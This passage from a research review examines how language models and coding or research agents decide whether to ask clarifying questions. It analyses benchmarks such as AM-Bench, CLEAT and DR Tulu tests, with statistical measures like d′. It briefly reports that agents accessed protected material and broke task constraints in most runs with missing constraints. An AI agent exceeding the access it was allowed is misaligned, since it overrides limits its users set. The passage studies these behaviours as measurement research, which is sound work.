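Gemini and Claude asked questions almost only when instructions were underspecified, and across all three models 164 of the 168 questions concerned the omitted detail. Comparing underspecified with fully specified instructions would therefore show a difference of nearly 100 points for Gemini and about 75 for Claude. Comparing Lisa with Pia shows a difference of only 2 points for Gemini and 8 for Claude. Both models seem to have reacted to the missing detail whether or not the context supplied it.

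Gemini asked Pia about nearly all 12 incomplete instructions, so it can't have stopped asking once it had evidence of how reliable she is. A few questions before then would have been reasonable.

GPT-5.1's near-zero question rates probably have a different cause, the penalty for asking. The model did distinguish between the speakers in a separate experiment without questions, in which models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. Its ratings for underspecified instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, a bigger gap than Gemini's (0.3) or Claude's (0.1).

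Bila and colleagues contrast the models with people, who asked Lisa more questions than Pia. The half of participants who asked anything, 40 people, averaged 7.4 questions to Lisa and 5.5 to Pia, although nobody replied to them. If the other half, who asked nothing, are included, the difference shrinks to about one question, the same as Claude's. Claude's difference could be chance, since the totals imply only four sessions per model, but these figures don't establish that people adapt better than Claude does.

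### Training with a stated price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the prompt and trained a model to respond to it. The assistant, Google's small Gemma 2 9B, could answer a question, list answers for several readings, or ask a clarifying question first. Its reward was

accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (words in the answer),

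where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The price of a question, *α*, was 0, 2 or 20.

Before training, the model asked clarifying questions for 66.8% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 64.8% of unambiguous ones, even though its prompt explained the reward and gave examples. It also asked more often when the penalty for asking was higher.

Berant and colleagues simulated many conversations for each question, with a second copy of the model playing a user who had one reading in mind. They found which course of action earned the highest average reward across the question's readings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that course. They repeated the process twice. Averaging across readings keeps the assistant from learning to guess just because a guess was lucky.

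The table also gives results for PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. These questions can be ambiguous because, for example, a report's table lists the same debt for two years. The last column gives *d′*, which is calculated from the two rates and measures sensitivity separately from readiness to ask.

| Questions | Assistant | Ambiguous | Unambiguous | Difference | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
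| AmbigQA | Prompted | 66.8% | 64.8% | 2 points | 0.06 |
| AmbigQA | Trained | 40.3% | 26.5% | 14 points | 0.38 |
| PACIFIC | Prompted | 18.0% | 4.8% | 13 points | 0.75 |
| PACIFIC | Trained | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22 points | 0.64 |

On AmbigQA, training made the model less ready to ask and better at choosing when to ask. If only its readiness had fallen, the rates of asking would have ended up at about 34% and 32%. On PACIFIC, the difference grew by a similar number of percentage points (9), but *d′* fell slightly, so the difference grew because the model asked more often, not because it distinguished the questions better.

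The test questions are not minimal pairs, and the training questions came from the same collections, so the model could have learned surface cues that go with ambiguity in those collections. For AmbigQA, Berant and colleagues kept only questions on which another model agreed with the human label, which probably made the ambiguous and unambiguous questions easier to tell apart.

The published margins of error are also too narrow. Their size suggests that they were calculated as if every simulated conversation were independent, although all the AmbigQA conversations come from 382 questions. The 2-point difference before training could easily be chance, but the 14-point difference is probably too large for that.

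Asking about an unambiguous query is also not always a mistake here. The rates are averages over all three values of *α*, the penalty for asking, and an unnecessary question carries no penalty when *α* is zero.

Difficulty also affects what such training teaches. When the untrained Gemma had to ask first every time, its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions rose only from 14.3 to 16.3, probably because it often didn't know the answer under any reading. On PACIFIC, where the answer is in a document, the same rule raised accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7. A model rewarded for results may therefore learn not to ask about ambiguous questions that it can't answer anyway, even if it recognizes the ambiguity. This means difficulty can keep a model from asking about real ambiguity, as well as prompt questions that only seem to be a response to ambiguity.

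### Asking often and asking in the right places

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents by comparing two continuations of the same conversation, one where the agent asks a particular question and one where it continues as it otherwise would have. The question's value is how much it improves the result on average. If two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers has no value, while asking about a deadline may determine which flight to book. By this measure, a question about a hard but clear task should also have little value, because the user's reply doesn't make the task easier.

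One of their benchmarks, IN3, contains both underspecified and fully specified instructions. Huang and colleagues define two measures for it. The *vague ask rate* is the share of underspecified instructions on which the agent asks before answering. *Judgement accuracy* also counts whether it goes ahead on fully specified ones. If a share *v* of the instructions is underspecified, and the agent asks at rate *h* on those and *f* on the others, then

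judgement accuracy = *vh* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*).

Two methods with the same vague ask rate can differ in judgement accuracy simply because one asks more needless questions. Suppose half of the instructions are underspecified and both methods ask a question on 80% of them. If one method also asks on 20% of the fully specified instructions and the other on 60%, their judgement accuracies are 80% and 60%.

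With Qwen3-4B as the agent, judgement accuracy was 65.7% without training and 66.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning on task results. Training on demonstrations raised it to 77.5%, and CLEAT raised it to 84.0%. These figures suggest that the methods differ in how well they choose when to ask. But if more than 84% of the instructions were underspecified, an agent that always asked would score higher than CLEAT. Only reporting *h* and *f* separately can rule out a general readiness to ask as the explanation.

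### Several prompts and several prices

The pair difference *h* − *f* can't be larger than *h* or 1 − *f*. If a model asks a question on 1% of ambiguous versions, as Su and Cardie's models did on average, the difference can't exceed 1 percentage point. The same limit applies to a model that asks on 99% of clear versions.

The next table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical model whose sensitivity stays at *d′* = 1.5 while its instructions make it increasingly ready to ask.

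| Instruction | Ambiguous versions | Clear versions | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer directly" | 4% | 0.1% | 4 points |
| "You may ask questions" | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| "Ask if you are unsure" | 77% | 23% | 55 points |
| "Questions are free and welcome" | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| "Check with the user first" | 99.9% | 96% | 4 points |

An experimenter who used only the first or the last instruction would conclude that the model hardly responds to ambiguity. With 50 pairs, a difference of 4 percentage points corresponds to two questions.

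A better test therefore runs the same pairs under several instructions and compares models at a similar false-ask rate. If, at a false-ask rate of 10%, one model asks for clarification on 60% of ambiguous versions and another on 25%, the first is better at telling ambiguous versions from clear ones, even if the two needed different instructions to reach that rate. The experimenter should choose the instructions using a separate set of pairs, because picking the ones that give the largest difference on the test pairs would exaggerate the result.

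Deducting points for each question can serve the same purpose, and in the block-building game the deduction can vary without changing the best strategy. Relying on the natural assumption with Lisa loses 3.3 points on average, so asking her improves the expected score at any deduction below 13.3 points, while asking Pia never improves it. A 10-point deduction might make Gemini more selective, and a 1-point deduction might lead GPT-5.1 to ask questions.

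The experimenter has to check that the penalty for asking works as intended, though. On AmbigQA, Berant and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for clarification more often as the penalty rose, on about 24% of questions with no penalty, 34% with a penalty of 2 and 50% with a penalty of 20. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose (34%, 30% and 22%), as intended, and the trained Gemma showed a larger drop (55%, 43% and 18%). These rates combine ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so they show that the penalty changed how readily the models asked, but not whether it changed the difference between the two kinds of question.

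Some models may ask almost no questions, whatever the prompt. Qwen-7B almost never asked in the reference game, even though its instructions were to ask when unsure. For such a model, the pair difference can't show whether it recognises ambiguity, and certainty ratings like those in the block-building game are a better measure.

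## Do agents ask more often when a task description is incomplete?

In the Anna pair, the model gets the whole contact list at once, but an agent often has to open files and call tools before it can tell whether a request is ambiguous. This makes minimal pairs harder to build, because deleting a detail from the request creates ambiguity only if the detail is also missing from every file, tool name, tool description and search result the agent can reach.

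*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. Its instructions for writing the incomplete versions call for checking the request and the tools together, so that no tool reveals the removed information. One of its examples, a sales report, still has this problem. The complete version specifies which tool reads the authoritative data. The ambiguous version tells the agent to work out the right source, but that tool is still called "task_read_primary_data", and the request still rules out the "adjacent" and "archive" sources, so a careful agent can identify the right source without asking.

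An agent may also search when it should ask. When AM-Bench tasks left the source or tool unclear, agents averaged 181,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 107,000 on complete versions. They asked the user in only 11.7% of the unclear runs. Searching sometimes worked. One agent consulted misleading sources in 61 of 81 such runs and still completed the task in 30 of those 61. But on DiscoBench's search questions, The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that extra searching did worse than guessing.

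One way to limit the problem is to change only the instructions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* for 69 families of tasks in running software systems, keeping the environment and the correct safe action fixed. The agent can then look up the same things in every version, but the change in wording may still act as a cue.

### Forty-eight tasks in seven versions

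Each AM-Bench task has one complete version and six incomplete ones. In each incomplete version, one part of the description is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (the result the user wants), the context (which inputs and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do or access). GPT-5.6 Sol drafted these versions and the researchers reviewed them.

The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, which are the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out its tool calls. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs in which the agent asked the user for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels.

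| Incomplete part | Clarification rate | Largest possible pair difference | Clarification rate in avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 11 points | 12.7% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 29 points | 37.0% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 9 points | 13.2% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 13 points | 16.5% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 3 points | 7.0% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 2 points | 4.2% |

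The pair difference also depends on the clarification rate on complete versions, which the published tables don't list but which must be above a certain minimum. On complete versions, the NullClaw harness's clarification rate was 6.34 points above the average of the other three harnesses, whose rates had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. Rates can't be negative, so those three must average at least 1.37/√2, or about 1%. NullClaw's rate must then be at least 7.3%, and the average over all four harnesses at least about 2.5%. Subtracting 2.5 points from each clarification rate gives the limits in the table.

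The data allow a closer estimate for GLM-5.3 running in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. This agent asked and then left the task unfinished, without breaking any constraint, in 39.0% of runs with a missing goal and 0.7% of runs with complete task descriptions, a difference of about 38 points. The difference is about 8 points for missing context and slightly below zero for missing constraints. These figures exclude any questions in runs where the agent finished the task or broke a constraint.

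Agents ask more often when the goal is missing, at least in this combination, but as a group they still asked in only about a third of runs. When constraints were unclear, they asked barely more often than on complete versions, and possibly no more often.

Agents asked more often when goals or context were missing than when they were ambiguous, but this was not true for constraints. The gap was largest for goals, at about 19 percentage points, and appeared for every model and every harness. For context it was only about 4 points, partly because NullClaw asked more often when context was ambiguous. Without NullClaw, the rate of asking roughly doubled, from about 6% with ambiguous context to 12% with missing context.

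### Asking where the answer matters

A failure counts as avoidable to the extent that the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version. If agents asked mainly when an information gap was about to make them fail, the last column of the table would be well above the clarification rate. For ambiguous goals it could have been as high as about 24%, but it was 12.7%, slightly below the overall rate. Only missing goals show a difference of more than 2 points, and even that may be exaggerated, because an unanswered question often leaves the task unfinished and so turns the run into a failure.

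This suggests that agents react more to the kind of gap than to whether it matters for the task. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found similar evidence in a test with closer control over wording. Agents were given 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the request and records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others had similar wording but left it unchanged. Across four models, agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that didn't.

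Zhou compares facts within a task, so neither the length of the request nor the agent's general readiness to ask can explain the gap between the two kinds of fact. But an agent can uncover a fact without specifically asking for it, because an operator may mention several facts in reply to one broad question.

### The same model in four harnesses

The next table gives clarification rates for each combination of model and harness, averaged over the six incomplete versions.

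| Model | Codex | NanoBot | OpenClaw | NullClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 32.1% |
| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 26.6% |

Of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked clarifying questions least often in OpenClaw and most often in NullClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked nearly twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw. A clarification rate measured in one harness therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

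Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points. That result depends on one harness, NullClaw, without which the standard deviations are 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models. It is therefore safer to conclude that a harness can change how often a model asks than that harnesses generally matter more than models.

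The reason NullClaw asked so many questions is unknown. It ran with memory switched off and with restrictions on where it could work and which commands it could run, while Codex ran with its approval checks bypassed. The labels count requests for permission as clarification, so some of NullClaw's extra questions may have been about those restrictions. Sorting the questions by subject would test this.

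A harness can also make asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* notes that Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity have such a tool built in, while OpenCode does not, so the researchers added one. Even with the tool, Codex solved only 7% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and Claude Code only 3%. Tuning the agents' "skills" raised these shares to 53% and 15%. The two harnesses may also have used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness.

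Comparing the complete and incomplete versions of a task within one harness cancels out a constant tendency to ask, but it doesn't make the results comparable across harnesses. NullClaw asked 17.0 points more often than the other three harnesses on incomplete versions and 6.3 points more often on complete ones, so its pair difference was about 11 points larger. A greater readiness to ask could explain that entire gap. *d′* measures sensitivity to missing information separately from readiness to ask, but which harness scores higher on it depends on how often the other three asked on complete versions, which is unknown. If they asked on 1% of complete versions, *d′* would be about 1.0 for them and 0.8 for NullClaw. If they asked on 3%, it would be about 0.6 for them and 0.7 for NullClaw.

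### One file, three requests

In one AM-Bench task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. The table compares the task's complete version with the two versions that change the goal.

| Feature | Complete | Ambiguous goal | Missing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | Count the lines and submit the number | "Pick a suitable summary" of the file | None, only the file's location |
| Length | About 125 words | About 70 words | About 50 words |
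| Submission tool, output file and format | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Rule against including other records | No exceptions | Allows them if the result "clearly requires" it | Same exception |
| Advice on finding information | Read this file only | Use the tools to gather what is needed | None |
| Vague word for the result | None | "Suitable" | None |

The edits change the goal and almost everything that could act as a surface cue. They also loosen a constraint, although these versions are supposed to change only the goal.

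A more basic problem with the ambiguous version is that its scoring requires a line count, although "Pick a suitable summary" leaves the choice to the agent. A sensible assistant would pick one without asking. The request has several acceptable results and the user hasn't asked for a particular one, so no question is needed under the definition of real ambiguity used here.

The version with the missing goal does require a question, because it gives a file's location and some prohibitions but no task. But an agent can notice this without comparing possible readings. Also, only the ambiguous version advises the agent to gather information with the tools, which may encourage it to search instead of asking. If other tasks have similar wording, this could account for some of the 19-point gap between missing and ambiguous goals.

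The low rates for constraints need the same caution. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The tool descriptions also no longer mention that the material is private. An agent that opens the material is following the request, but the scoring counts opening it as a violation.

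Across all tasks, agents broke the original constraints in 95% of runs with missing constraints. If this example is typical, much of that figure comes from requests that allowed what the original constraints forbade, and the 4.9% clarification rate doesn't show that agents overlook ambiguous rules. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test. It forbids "clearly" secret material, while a tool's description presents the packet as part of submitting the work. But this version also tells the agent to decide for itself whether it needs the readiness profile.

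A closer pair would keep the request the same and change one word in a file. Suppose the user writes "Submit the count specified in the client's brief", and the folder holds two briefs from that client, with nothing to show which one applies. In the ambiguous version, one brief specifies a line count and the other a word count. In the clear version, both specify a line count.

This design benefits from the agent's ability to look things up. The agent sees the same material in both versions until it opens the brief that differs, so questions asked before then should be equally common in both and cancel out. A question can be a response to the conflict only if the agent has already opened both briefs, so the experimenter should also report how often agents did so.

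### Research agents that state an assumption

A deep research agent searches the web or scientific papers over many steps and writes a long report with sources. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their queries to such agents. Three junior researchers used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded their queries when a report disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first, usually about the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer.

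Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove these details or make them vague in queries from three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. They gave the queries to three agents without warning them that anything might be missing. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the replies by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of recognising a gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on 192 replies (kappa 0.92).

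The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three benchmarks. The remaining replies showed no recognition.

| What the query lacks | DR Tulu asks | DR Tulu assumes | GPT-5.4 asks | GPT-5.4 assumes | Tongyi asks | Tongyi assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0% | 11–38% | 0–2% | 9–37% | 0% | 4–14% |
| Scope | 0% | 7–42% | 0–2% | 5–43% | 0% | 3–15% |
| Technical term | 0–0.4% | 15–53% | 0–10% | 10–43% | 0–4% | 4–18% |
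| All that apply | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 0.5–2% | 6–18% |

The published rates don't include complete queries, so nobody can calculate a pair difference from them. For GPT-5.4, the lightly edited queries give a rough substitute. It asked for clarification on at most 2% of queries that lacked only their scope, and it presumably asked no more often on complete ones. If so, removing all the details raised its clarification rate by 11 to 18 points. The other two agents almost never asked.

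GPT-5.4 seems to have asked more often when a gap was easier to notice. On the ResearchQA benchmark, removing a query's scope lowered the model's average score from 0.61 to 0.47, and making a technical term vague lowered it to 0.45. Despite these similar drops, it asked clarifying questions on 1.7% of the queries with the scope removed and 9.5% of those with a vague term. A query without its scope usually still reads like a normal question, whereas a vague term leaves an odd phrase. For instance, one query that had named a species became a question about trapping nets in "a fungus". The two groups contain partly different queries, so this comparison is only suggestive.

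In AM-Bench, deleting the goal led to more questions than making it vague, but here, replacing a term with a vague one led to more questions than deleting the scope. How often agents ask may depend less on whether a detail is deleted or made vague than on whether the resulting task description looks incomplete.

Counting only questions is a mistake because it would group an agent that states an assumption with one that missed the ambiguity. For example, DR Tulu's reply about the fungus noted that "trapping nets" could refer to more than one kind of structure and covered two of them. A test that counts only questions would still record this reply as a failure.

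Stating an assumption can also be better than asking a question. The version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used can't continue a conversation, so a question would leave the user with no report and a new query to write. A report based on a stated assumption may be useful, and the user can see what to correct. However, in three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those in which the agent showed no sign of recognizing the gap, perhaps because agents stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious.

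A paired test should therefore report how much more often an agent asks a question when the query is ambiguous, and how much more often it either asks or states an assumption. Suppose an agent asks about 5% of ambiguous queries and states an assumption for another 35%, while it asks about 1% of clear queries and states an assumption for another 10%. The differences are 4 points for questions alone and 29 points for questions and assumptions together. The first measures whether the agent asks the user to resolve the ambiguity, and the second measures whether it reacts to the ambiguity at all.

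The clear versions are even more important for measuring assumptions than for measuring questions, because research reports often include assumptions as a matter of style. On DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 stated an assumption for 37% of queries that lacked only a preference and for 33% of those that lacked everything. Some of the drop is because the model asked questions instead, but a habit of stating assumptions would also produce rates this similar. An assumption should count only if it concerns the detail that the experimenter changed.

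"No recognition" is also not always a failure, because an agent may have nothing to recognise if the query can still be answered well without the missing details. One query asked how methotrexate works in treating moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis. The question is still clear without "moderate-to-severe", and DR Tulu's report got full marks for both versions. In another query, the vaguer version replaced sodium hydroxide with "a base" and zeolite with "a mineral adsorbent", and DR Tulu's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.
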